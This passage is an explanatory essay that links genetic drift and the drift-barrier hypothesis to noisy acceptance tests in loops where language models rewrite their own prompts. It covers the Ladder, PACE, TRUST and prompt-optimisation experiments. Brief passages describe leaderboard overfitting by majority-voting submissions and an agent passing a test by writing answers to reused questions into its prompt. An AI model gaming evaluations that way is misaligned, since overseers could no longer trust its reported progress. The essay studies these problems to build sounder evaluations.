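When no breeder is selecting, there is no record to misread, but chance still affects which variants spread. An animal with a slightly better gene may die in a flood while one with a slightly worse gene raises many young. Such random changes in how common a variant is are called genetic drift, which is different from the drift per proposal in earlier sections. A mutation is fixed when every member of the population carries it, much as an accepted candidate replaces the incumbent.

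In 1968, Motoo Kimura proposed that most molecular evolutionary change comes from neutral mutations that genetic drift has fixed. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* recounts how Tomoko Ohta extended this idea to slightly harmful mutations. In Ohta's nearly neutral theory, selection reliably removes such a mutation only if its disadvantage is large enough relative to genetic drift, which is stronger in small populations.

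*Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* gives a formula for the probability that a new harmful mutation becomes fixed. For organisms with one copy of each gene, it is

P = (e^(2sN) − 1)⁻¹ × (e^(2s) − 1)

Here s is the mutation's disadvantage, and N is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of genetic drift. A neutral mutation has a probability 1/N of becoming fixed, because each of the N copies of the gene is equally likely to be the one that all later copies descend from.

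The example is a mutation that reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 0.1% (s = 0.001). The last column compares it with a mutation that increases the number by 0.1% (s = −0.001).

| Effective population size | Probability of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation | Advantage of an equally helpful mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 90% as likely | 1.2 times as likely |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 31% as likely | 7 times as likely |
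| 10,000 | 4 in a trillion | 1 in 24 million | 480 million times as likely |

In the population of 100, the harmful mutation is almost as likely to spread as a neutral one. If all mutations were of these two kinds, this population would get worse on average once harmful mutations were more than about 1.2 times as common as helpful ones. The population of 1,000 would not get worse on average until the ratio passed 7. Real mutations are far more often harmful than helpful, so μ is negative, unlike in breeding. With enough randomness, the population then declines instead of improving, as does a keep-if-better chain whose proposals are harmful on average.

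Comparisons between species support the theory. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, estimated effective population sizes for 120 species, from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88.3 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*. In species with smaller effective populations, a larger share of the genetic variation tended to alter proteins. Such changes are often harmful, so this pattern is expected if selection removes them less effectively in small populations.

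### The drift barrier

The same reasoning applies to how accurately organisms copy their DNA. Mutations do more harm than good on average, so a gene variant that lowers the mutation rate should usually be an advantage. But the lower the rate already is, the fewer mutations are left to prevent. Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis is that the mutation rate falls until a further reduction would give too small an advantage to overcome genetic drift.

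Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, give formulas that show where the barrier lies. Suppose each individual has an average of 0.02 new harmful mutations, each of which reduces fitness by 7%. A variant prevents a quarter of them, or 0.005 per individual. In a sexual species, recombination usually separates the variant from the genes it has protected within about two generations. Its advantage is therefore only

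2 × 0.005 × 0.07 / 1.07 ≈ 0.00065

Selection is effective when the advantage exceeds 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, so here N must be more than about 760. If the mutation rate is already 100 times lower, selection for a variant that prevents a quarter of the remaining mutations is effective only when N is more than 76,000. In an asexual species, the variant stays with the genes it has protected, so its advantage is the full 0.005 at the original mutation rate. A population of just over 100 is then enough.

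Random changes to the genes for DNA copying and repair probably damage them more often than improve them, so without selection the mutation rate would rise. Under the hypothesis, the rate settles where selection balances this tendency and genetic drift, much as the chain settles at its plateau.

Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2012) tested the idea in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution*. They sequenced four lines of the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* after an average of 1,730 cell divisions and found about 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ single-letter mutations per site per division. They also measured the mutation rate of a bacterium with a very small genome. Across species, mutation rates were lower where effective populations were larger and where genomes contained more coding DNA, which gives harmful mutations more places to occur. The relationship with coding DNA could explain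 why some single-celled organisms with large genomes have lower rates than bacteria.

Lafond and colleagues list mutation rates of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per site per generation for humans and 7.6 × 10⁻¹² for the single-celled *Tetrahymena*, about a 1,600-fold difference. But estimates for the same species can also differ widely. A later study they cite puts the rate for *Chlamydomonas* at 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 14 times the figure from Sung and colleagues.

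Such errors matter because researchers often calculate the effective population size from the mutation rate. Lewin and Eyre-Walker, for example, divide a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate and a constant. If the measured mutation rate is ten times too high, the estimated population is ten times too small, so measurement error alone can create some of the predicted relationship. This error is unlikely to explain differences of more than a thousandfold, but it could mislead researchers comparing similar species.

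A study of 55 vertebrate species found lower mutation rates in those with larger effective populations, even after accounting for shared ancestry. But other traits may also be responsible, because species with small populations tend to have long generations. According to Lafond and colleagues, Weinstein and Roy (2026) took such traits into account and found that generation time influenced both mutation rate and effective population size, while population size had no independent effect on mutation rate.

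de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, point out that rates per generation vary only about tenfold among animals, although generation times vary a thousandfold. One explanation keeps the drift barrier but adds a second effect. If a variant causes extra mutations every year, it does more harm in a long-lived species, which may offset the stronger genetic drift there. Another is that accurate copying costs time and energy, so the best rate is above zero. So far, Lafond and colleagues find good evidence of such costs only in viruses that store their genes as RNA.

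A finding in yeast appears to count against the hypothesis. Liu and Zhang found that deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, lowered the mutation rate of baker's yeast by 42%. Under the hypothesis, selection would be expected to have fixed such a simple improvement in a species with a large population. In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, they argue that selection maintains the rate. But a variant that lowers the mutation rate in the laboratory may have other harmful effects or work differently in the wild. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* makes this point about similar variants in bacteria and concludes that finding them does not refute the hypothesis.

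The supporting evidence comes from comparing cells with one and two sets of chromosomes. Selection should improve DNA copying most in the form a species usually takes. Baker's yeast usually has two sets and fission yeast usually has one, and each mutates less in its usual form. Each comparison uses the same genetic background, so species differences in lifespan or body size can't explain the results. However, the comparisons test whether stronger selection makes copying more accurate, not whether population size limits that accuracy. The case for the drift barrier is therefore strongest for the large differences in mutation rate between microbes and vertebrates, and much weaker for differences among vertebrates.

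### Chance without a faulty score

In natural selection, the randomness lies in which individuals reproduce, and there is no measured score. A mutation can therefore spread by luck without its value being overestimated, and there is no counterpart to an incumbent's inflated stored score. Only the part of the theory about true value applies. A team can reduce its noise by measuring again, but genetic drift weakens only if the effective population grows.

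A mutation also competes in every generation until it disappears or becomes fixed, so a single comparison doesn't decide its fate. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, a neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 4N generations to do so. *Frail Hypotheses in Evolutionary Biology* considers an animal population of 100,000 with a mutation rate like that of humans. In the time one neutral mutation takes to become fixed, any particular mutation would arise well over a hundred times.

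A population holds many variants at once, whereas a keep-if-better chain holds one incumbent. In a sexual population, recombination can combine improvements that arose in different individuals. In an asexual one, those improvements compete, and a harmful mutation can spread because it shares a genome with a helpful one. A mutation that raises the mutation rate can spread in the same way. Lafond and colleagues describe a laboratory population of *E. coli* that, after about 25,000 generations, acquired a mutation that raised its mutation rate 150-fold. Within about 10,000 more generations, two other mutations had appeared, each of which halved the rate. A team faces a similar problem when a candidate combines several edits, because the keep-if-better rule accepts or rejects them together.

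## Tests that demand evidence before a change is kept

A team can keep its incumbent until a statistical test gives strong evidence that a candidate is better. The test starts from the null hypothesis, here that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and accepts the candidate only if the results would be surprising under that assumption. The level of the test, usually 5%, is the highest chance of accepting a candidate that is no better. The keep-if-better rule is a test at a level of about 50%, because a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent wins half of all fresh comparisons.

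### Many tests on one data set

At a 5% significance level, a useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if a team runs independent tests on 20 useless candidates, at least one passes 64% of the time. Scientists face the same problem, called multiple testing, when they try many hypotheses on one data set and report those that pass. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this problem in language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts. Such an agent may use the keep-if-better rule hundreds of times on the same few test questions, with a very lenient significance level and no correction for the number of tests.

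Reusing the questions also makes the tests depend on one another. Earlier scores determine which version the agent keeps and what it tries next, so the questions used to evaluate later candidates have already partly shaped them.

The usual corrections for multiple testing suit a list of tests fixed in advance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 100 candidates a 5% level becomes 0.05% for each. With normal errors, this roughly doubles the gain a candidate has to show, from 1.6 to 3.3 standard errors. In an open-ended process, the number of tests is unknown, and a high guess makes real improvements hard to accept. A larger test set reduces the noise only slowly. New questions for every candidate would solve the problem of reuse, but few agents have a steady supply of questions with known answers.

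### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions had this problem earlier. Participants submit answers to a test whose correct answers the organizers keep secret, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a participant can learn about a test's answers from its scores. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits random answers many times. Every submission has a true accuracy of 50%, but about half score slightly higher by luck. The participant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. By a rough calculation, doing this with 1,000 random submissions produces a set of answers that scores about 61% on the test, while accuracy on new questions stays at 50%. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, because the vote combines many small lucky gains.

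The Ladder restricts what participants see:

1. The organizers choose a step η, for example 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They score each submission privately.
3. If the score beats the best released score by more than η, they release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise they show the old best score again.

A participant whose submission fails doesn't learn how close it came to passing. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if each improvement must be at least η, the best score can rise only about 1/η times. With η = 0.1, about ten entries are enough to record everything the participant has learned from the test, even after 1,000 submissions. Such a short record can lead the participant to only a limited number of different submissions, and a large enough test scores all of them accurately at once.

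Blum and Hardt turn this counting argument into a guarantee. After k submissions to a test with n questions, the probability that the released score differs from the best true score so far by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm. With the best choice of step, the error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the best step is about 8 points, and the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the released score is within about 22 points of the truth. But this margin grows to only about 26 points with a million submissions.

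The method did much better in simulations, where Blum and Hardt tested a version without a fixed step. This version releases a score if it beats the old best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Under their attack, the bias was no larger than the gain expected by luck from the best single random submission, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions. The Ladder thus replaces a sum of errors with roughly the largest single error, as a stored score does for a keep-if-better chain. The one-standard-error rule corresponds to a test at a significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic because it does not correct for reuse or for the number of tests.

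"The Ladder" also recomputed the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions, and they barely changed. The Ladder algorithm therefore did little harm there, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the original leaderboard had hardly any inflation to remove.

The guarantee requires that participants learn nothing about the test except the released scores, and an agent that reads the questions it got wrong learns far more. A participant with several accounts also gets around the limit, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Even when the conditions hold, the Ladder guarantees only that the best score is roughly right, so a new best may still be worse than the version it replaces.

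### A bet on every untied question

PACE tests each replacement separately, by betting on the candidate. It works as follows:

1. Give the incumbent and the candidate the same question.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the question.
3. Otherwise, bet a fixed fraction of an imaginary fortune on the candidate. The fortune starts at 1. With a bet of one half, it grows by half if only the candidate was right and shrinks by half if only the incumbent was right.
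4. Accept the candidate as soon as the fortune reaches 1/α, where α is the level of the test. If the questions run out first, keep the incumbent.

At α = 0.05, the fortune has to reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so a candidate without losses needs eight wins. Nine wins and one loss give 19.2, so a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. A candidate with five losses needs 16 wins, and one with ten losses needs 25.

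The level follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it is expected to win at most half of the untied questions, so the bets are fair or worse and the expected fortune never exceeds 1. Let p be the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20, and suppose the gambler stops there. Because the fortune is never negative, its expected value is then at least 20p. That value can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, recall Ville's image of a gambler who starts with one coin and keeps playing to win the casino's entire capital.

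The argument holds no matter when the gambler looks at the fortune or decides to stop. But with an ordinary 5% test, a commuter who keeps timing two equally fast roads until one looks significantly faster has well over a 5% chance of a false result. This practice is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. PACE can check after every question and stop early when the candidate is clearly better.

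The next table gives the chance of acceptance when the two versions differ on 16 questions.

| Share of untied questions the candidate truly wins | Keep-if-better | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 60% | 72% | 9% |
| 70% | 93% | 29% |
| 80% | 99% | 64% |

PACE nearly eliminates useless changes, but it also rejects most moderate improvements. More questions don't always fix this, because betting half of the test's current wealth on each untied question is too much when the candidate's advantage is small. A loss shrinks the wealth by a larger factor than a win grows it, so the wealth tends to fall toward zero in the long run if the candidate wins less than about 63% of the untied questions. A smaller bet would work better for small advantages but would take longer to detect a large improvement.

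The test also treats all questions as interchangeable. A candidate with 25 wins and 10 losses may pass, even though it fails 10 questions that the incumbent answered correctly. *SAGE* combines a paired test with a filter against edits that raise the average score while making the agent fail questions it already solves.

### What happened in the PACE experiments

ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which solved grade-school math problems. Another model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. Every decision used the same 40 questions, and 120 separate audit questions measured the effect of each accepted change. A change counted as false if audit accuracy stayed the same or fell.

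One set of runs, with five random seeds per model, started from a prompt containing a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. In the other set, with three seeds per model, the models answered with some randomness and there was no large improvement to find. The table shows averages per run, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Planted gain | Model size | Keep-if-better: accepted (false) | Keep-if-better: change in accuracy | PACE: accepted | PACE: change in accuracy |
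|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5B | 3.4 (42%) | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Yes | 3B | 3.0 (30%) | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No | 0.5B | 20.7 (82%) | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No | 1.5B | 15.3 (72%) | −3.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No | 3B | 13.3 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an improvement was planted, PACE accepted it in every run, accepted nothing else, and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the keep-if-better rule. When no improvement was planted, PACE accepted about one change across three runs for each of the two smaller models, and the averages imply that neither was a real improvement.

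ZayxShawn found the same large difference in accepted changes on a second set of math problems and on multiple-choice science questions. When those tests had no planted gain, the keep-if-better rule accepted 12 to 16 changes per run and PACE accepted none.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The smallest model's 4.9-point loss has a standard deviation of 3.0 points across three runs. For the 1.5B model, the standard deviation is 7.0 points, more than twice the average loss. PACE's apparent advantage on the 3B model with a planted gain is also within the noise, since the keep-if-better results varied by 30 points between runs.

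Many of the false changes probably did nothing. The 3B model accepted 13 changes per run, all of them false, and ended with the score it started with. The audit is also noisy. If a change affects a tenth of the answers, its measured effect on 120 questions has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the audit can't reliably distinguish slightly helpful changes from slightly harmful ones.

The planted gain of 57 percentage points made the task easy for PACE. On a set of 40 questions, a candidate has to be at least eight questions (20 points) ahead to pass, and the planted gain puts it about 23 ahead. ZayxShawn also tried a milder handicap whose removal was worth about 18 points, or an average lead of seven questions. In that test, PACE gained 14 points and the keep-if-better rule gained 18, even though 17% of the changes that rule accepted were harmful.

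An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in the main comparison with a planted gain and nearly as well without one. So most of the reliability seems to come from requiring strong evidence, and betting mainly lets the test stop early.

### When the 5% guarantee fails

Ville's inequality covers one candidate that the team has chosen before seeing its results on the questions. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the team picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the questions. If four useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 19% of the time.

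Reusing questions can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose the agent has seen eight questions that the incumbent got wrong and writes their answers into the prompt. If nothing else changes, the new prompt wins eight times in a row and passes, although it may be no better on new questions. But an incumbent that won partly by luck on the reused questions is harder for an unrelated candidate to replace, which makes the test stricter than its stated level. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover the effects of reuse over a whole run and relies on the experiments for that.

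Using separate data to choose a change and to confirm it avoids both problems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with an image classifier in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. In each of two rounds, they trained three variants, picked one using development images, and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images. The first round's pick gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 in the test, so they accepted it. The second round's pick gained 0.4 points on the development images and nothing in the test, so they rejected it. Its advantage in a final check on other images was only 0.04 points, so they lost almost nothing by rejecting it. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish, who also use sequential tests, can get fresh data by playing more games.

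### Controlling errors over a whole run

Even on fresh questions, PACE limits the error rate only for each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes, up to five may pass on average.

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of any false acceptance in a run of any length. They divide a total budget δ among the tests, for example by giving the kth test a level of δ/[k(k + 1)], so that the levels never add up to more than δ. With a total of 5% and PACE's bet of one half, the first candidate would need 10 straight wins, the tenth 19 and the hundredth 31. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) likewise gives each successive edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

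As the significance levels shrink, real improvements become harder to accept. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test with up to 512 observations detects a small real gain 28.7% of the time at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level of the tenth test. No test with 512 observations could detect it more than 14.6% of the time at that level. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) discuss the same problem, known as alpha-death, for medical software whose makers keep submitting updates. They avoid it by counting only the errors within a recent time window.

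The stricter standard may prevent little harm. In simulated runs of 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues found at least one false acceptance in 0.15–0.20% of runs under the stricter standard, with its shrinking levels, and in 3.35–3.95% under a constant level of 5%. But at least 98.7% of the reduction in such runs came from runs whose only falsely accepted changes had no effect, and final quality was lower under the stricter standard in all four settings.

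A less demanding goal is to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a betting test called TRUST, whose allowance for error grows with each accepted change. In their main experiments, the guarantee is that on average at most 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. This guarantee depends on a correction for reused questions, and they leave open how to determine from data how large that correction should be.

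Small losses can add up when a test tolerates them. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In one of their simulations, the policy allows an update to lower either of two accuracy measures by up to 5 points if the other improves. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. Every update meets the standard, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each update only with the latest version, both measures fell well below their starting values. Comparing each update with all previously approved versions kept the decline under control.

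### The cost of missed improvements

The threshold of a fixed-level test doesn't depend on how good the proposals usually are. With normal errors, a 5% test requires a measured gain of about 1.64e, whereas the best one-step threshold, −μe²/s², also depends on the proposals through μ and s. The table shows the expected true change over 100 proposals in the earlier model of fresh comparisons, with s = 1.

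| Mean μ | Noise e | Keep-if-better | 5% test | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | −9 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| −0.5 | 1 | +8 | +6 | +10 |
| 0 | 3 | +13 | +4 | +13 |

In the first row, the 5% test happens to be almost ideal, because its threshold of 4.9 is close to the best threshold, 4.5. In the other two rows, it does worse than the keep-if-better rule. A test is therefore most useful when proposals are usually harmful and comparisons are very noisy.

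Gao and colleagues found similarly mixed results with newer models. They ran PACE, TRUST and the keep-if-better rule for 30 rounds on three benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash with five seeds each. Between 35% and 65% of the changes that the keep-if-better rule accepted did not improve results on the test questions. PACE accepted no such changes in five of the six settings and few in the sixth. But it accepted only 4–16% of the real improvements, compared with 38–60% for the keep-if-better rule, and its final gain was smaller than that rule's in four of the six settings.

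Averaged over all six settings, the final gains were 23.6 points for the keep-if-better rule, 22.4 for PACE and 24.8 for TRUST. These differences are small given only five seeds per setting. PACE missed many improvements but still came close, presumably because large gains pass the test easily and account for most of the progress. The keep-if-better rule accepted many more changes, and the good ones largely made up for the bad ones.

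Two tests that limited the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run did much worse. One never accepted a change, and the other accepted only three across all its runs. Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules on reused questions and also found that none reliably improved whole runs.

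## Experiments with language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested acceptance rules in a loop where a language model rewrites its own instruction. The model starts with one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stays the same throughout a run, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. To compare recorded progress with real progress, Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions that the loop doesn't use to choose instructions.

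The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models. In the TREC task, the model gives a question one of 50 labels for the kind of answer it requires. In Banking77, the model gives a bank customer's message one of 77 labels. GSM8K is the set of grade-school math problems that ZayxShawn also used.

### Most rewrites make the instruction worse

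In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, including those the loop rejected.

| Model and task | First-round rewrites that improved accuracy | Later rewrites that improved accuracy | Average effect of later rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| 7B, TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| 7B, Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
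| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |

Each first-round percentage comes from only one or two runs, or at most eight rewrites. The later percentages are based on more data. Across all the models and tasks, only 4–39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent. Even when a 14B model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, only 9–20% did.

The average proposal is therefore harmful (μ is negative), so enough noise could make a chain of fresh comparisons decline.

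### Why candidates in one round share an error

All four candidates in a round compete against the same incumbent score. If the incumbent scores 5 points below its true accuracy on these questions, all four measured gains are 5 points too high, before counting each candidate's own luck. Hu and Tang therefore write

measured gain = true gain + c + η

where c is the error that all four candidates share and η is the candidate's own error. The candidates also resemble one another more than they resemble the incumbent, because the same model wrote them from the same prompt. In the data, a candidate's own error accounts for 44–60% of the noise variance, and the shared error accounts for the rest.

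The shared error can't change which candidate looks best, because it cancels when the loop compares candidates with one another. It can change whether the best candidate beats the incumbent. Before the loop decides whether to accept the best candidate, its expected overstatement is the earlier best-of-K formula plus the average shared error:

(1 − h_w²) σ_w κ + average of c

Here h_w² is the reliability of the measured gains within a round, σ_w is their standard deviation, and κ is 1.03 for four candidates.

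Suppose true gains within a round have a standard deviation of 7 points, and each candidate's own error on 16 questions has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Then h_w² is 0.61, and the top-scoring candidate's measured gain is about 3.6 points too high. With 256 questions, it is only about 0.3 points too high. Both overstatement figures assume that c averages zero, which is true for fresh questions but not for reused ones.

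### How well the noise model fits

Hu and Tang first tested the formula by setting aside some of the held-out questions as a pretend selection set. They picked each round's best candidate on that set and measured how much of its lead over the round's average remained on the other held-out questions. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% remained, depending on the model and task. The noise model's estimates of this share were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points with the actual distribution of true gains and 6.4 points with a normal distribution. The noise model's inputs came from the same runs, so this tests the formula but not its ability to forecast.

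For a stricter test, they used μ and s from earlier pilot runs to predict how much the evaluation would overstate the gains from changes accepted in the first round of new runs. With 16 questions, the average overstatement across 21 such changes was 9.1 points, and the prediction was 9.0. The observed and predicted averages were 3.2 and 3.8 points with 64 questions, and 0.1 and 1.3 with 256.

The noise model matches the measured overstatement much less closely on individual tasks. With 16 questions, the overstatement for the 1.5B model averaged 1.9 points on TREC, where the noise model gave 5.9, and 12.9 points on Banking77, where it gave 7.0. Each of these averages covers only four to six accepted changes, so chance could explain the mismatches and also part of the close overall match.

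### What the pre-registered runs found

In the exploratory experiments, Hu and Tang used only three runs per setting. They also took the examples of mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more varied examples as well as more accurate scores. For the main experiment, they wrote down five hypotheses in advance, used eight runs per setting and new held-out questions, and took the examples from a separate pool. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 were complete, and later changed it only to fix an output error.

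The table gives averages for the keep-if-better rule, in percentage points, with held-out accuracy as the true value.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | Overvaluation, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Overvaluation, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
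| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13–20 points too high with 16 questions and 1–5 points too high with 256. The larger question set reduced the overestimate by about 15 points in three settings and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so there is no clear sign of a benefit. This may be because a more accurate score helps only when some proposals are good. On GSM8K, no acceptance rule gained more than 3.1 points at any set size.

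Hu and Tang's exploratory runs suggested that the loop could make the model worse. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the 1.5B model lost an average of 5.4 points over three runs. In the eight pre-registered runs it lost an average of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and four runs ended below their starting accuracy. The score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points in these runs, so the loop recorded large progress with almost no real change and no reliable decline.

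### Stricter rules over whole runs

Two of the hypotheses concerned rules that should make better decisions than keep-if-better. A Bayesian rule uses values of μ and s from a pilot to shrink each measured gain, and accepts the best candidate only if its expected true gain is positive. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

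With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better, with a standard error of 1.2. An ordinary paired test at the 5% level did worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below keep-if-better with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. Even a candidate that loses no question to the incumbent must win at least five of the 16 to pass this test.

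The Bayesian rule had worked when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average keep-if-better decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayesian decision raised it by 0.28. The Bayesian rule did better mainly because it accepted fewer changes, 8% instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

Over a whole run, the incumbent's stored score may already make the loop less likely to accept changes, so a calibrated threshold would help less. A poor prior can also make results worse. On GSM8K, where μ and s came from a single pilot run, the Bayesian rule ended 5.7 points below keep-if-better.

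Estimating the prior during the run was even harder than estimating it from a pilot. In one development run, the estimate of s² fell to zero after two rounds. The shrinkage formula then replaced every measured gain with an outdated positive estimate of μ, so the loop accepted candidates that had scored worse than the incumbent. The run's true gain reached 18.4 points and then fell to 5.8. Hu and Tang afterwards required every accepted change to have a positive measured gain, but the repaired rule did not improve on keep-if-better in whole runs.

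### Lock-in

Hu and Tang use "lock-in" to mean that an incumbent's lucky score may block later candidates, as a lucky stored score does. In their formula, the incumbent's luck on the reused questions makes the shared error c negative on average, but less so if later rewrites inherit some of that luck.

Several results fit this explanation. With 16 questions, the incumbent's overvaluation had grown by an average of 7.6 points in rounds 1–3 and by 13.6 points in rounds 11–20. Changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 for the noise model with fresh questions. The gap narrowed with larger sets. The corresponding figures were 1.9 and 3.7 points with 64 questions, and 0.5 and 1.1 with 256.

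The loops also accepted fewer changes when the evaluation was noisier, as the theory of stored scores predicts. Over 32 runs, they accepted 69 changes with 16 questions and 150 with 256 questions. In fresh comparisons with mostly harmful proposals, more noise would have led to more acceptances. But ties count as rejections and are more common with 16 questions, which could explain some of the difference.

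None of this shows that lucky scores caused the loops to stall, because good proposals also become rarer as the instruction improves. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate, the share with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11–20. The share with a positive held-out gain fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loop was missing real improvements. But nearly all of those late gains were below 1.8 points, which could be noise in the held-out measurement. The share with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share with a positive measured gain.

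The most direct comparison used a new selection set of 64 questions in every round, so a lucky score in one round did not help the incumbent in later rounds. Over three runs on TREC, this loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16 but gained only 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This would be expected if an inflated score protects a good incumbent from being replaced by worse candidates. But the loop with new sets also had fewer valid candidates per round (2.3 instead of 3.1), and the model saw mistakes from a different set of questions each time, which could have affected the gain. A cleaner test would give two loops the same incumbent and the same proposals, and correct the incumbent's score in only one of them.

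### Starting from a good instruction

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which gained 37–39 points on TREC, almost all of them in the first round. They then restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of these runs. On TREC, only 5% of rewrites improved on this instruction. On Banking77, 45% did, but only 5% by more than 2 points.

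They also tested two existing programs that search for better prompts. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, rewrites them in response to mistakes, and returns the one with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and then searches it. The table compares the gain on the selection or validation set with the gain on held-out questions, in percentage points.

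| Search | Task | Recorded gain, 16 questions | True gain, 16 questions | Recorded gain, 256 questions | True gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, good start | TREC | +14.8 | −1.5 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Loop, good start | Banking77 | +11.7 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | +45.0 | +18.5 | +17.0 | +19.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | +22.5 | +3.7 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
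| GEPA, good start | TREC | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, good start | Banking77 | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | +11.2 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | +5.0 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

With 16 questions, the recorded gain is too high in every row. The loop results combine eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of these after seeing the first four, so they call the combined tests exploratory. The GEPA figures cover only the scores GEPA uses to choose between instructions. GEPA's developers report its accuracy on separate test sets.

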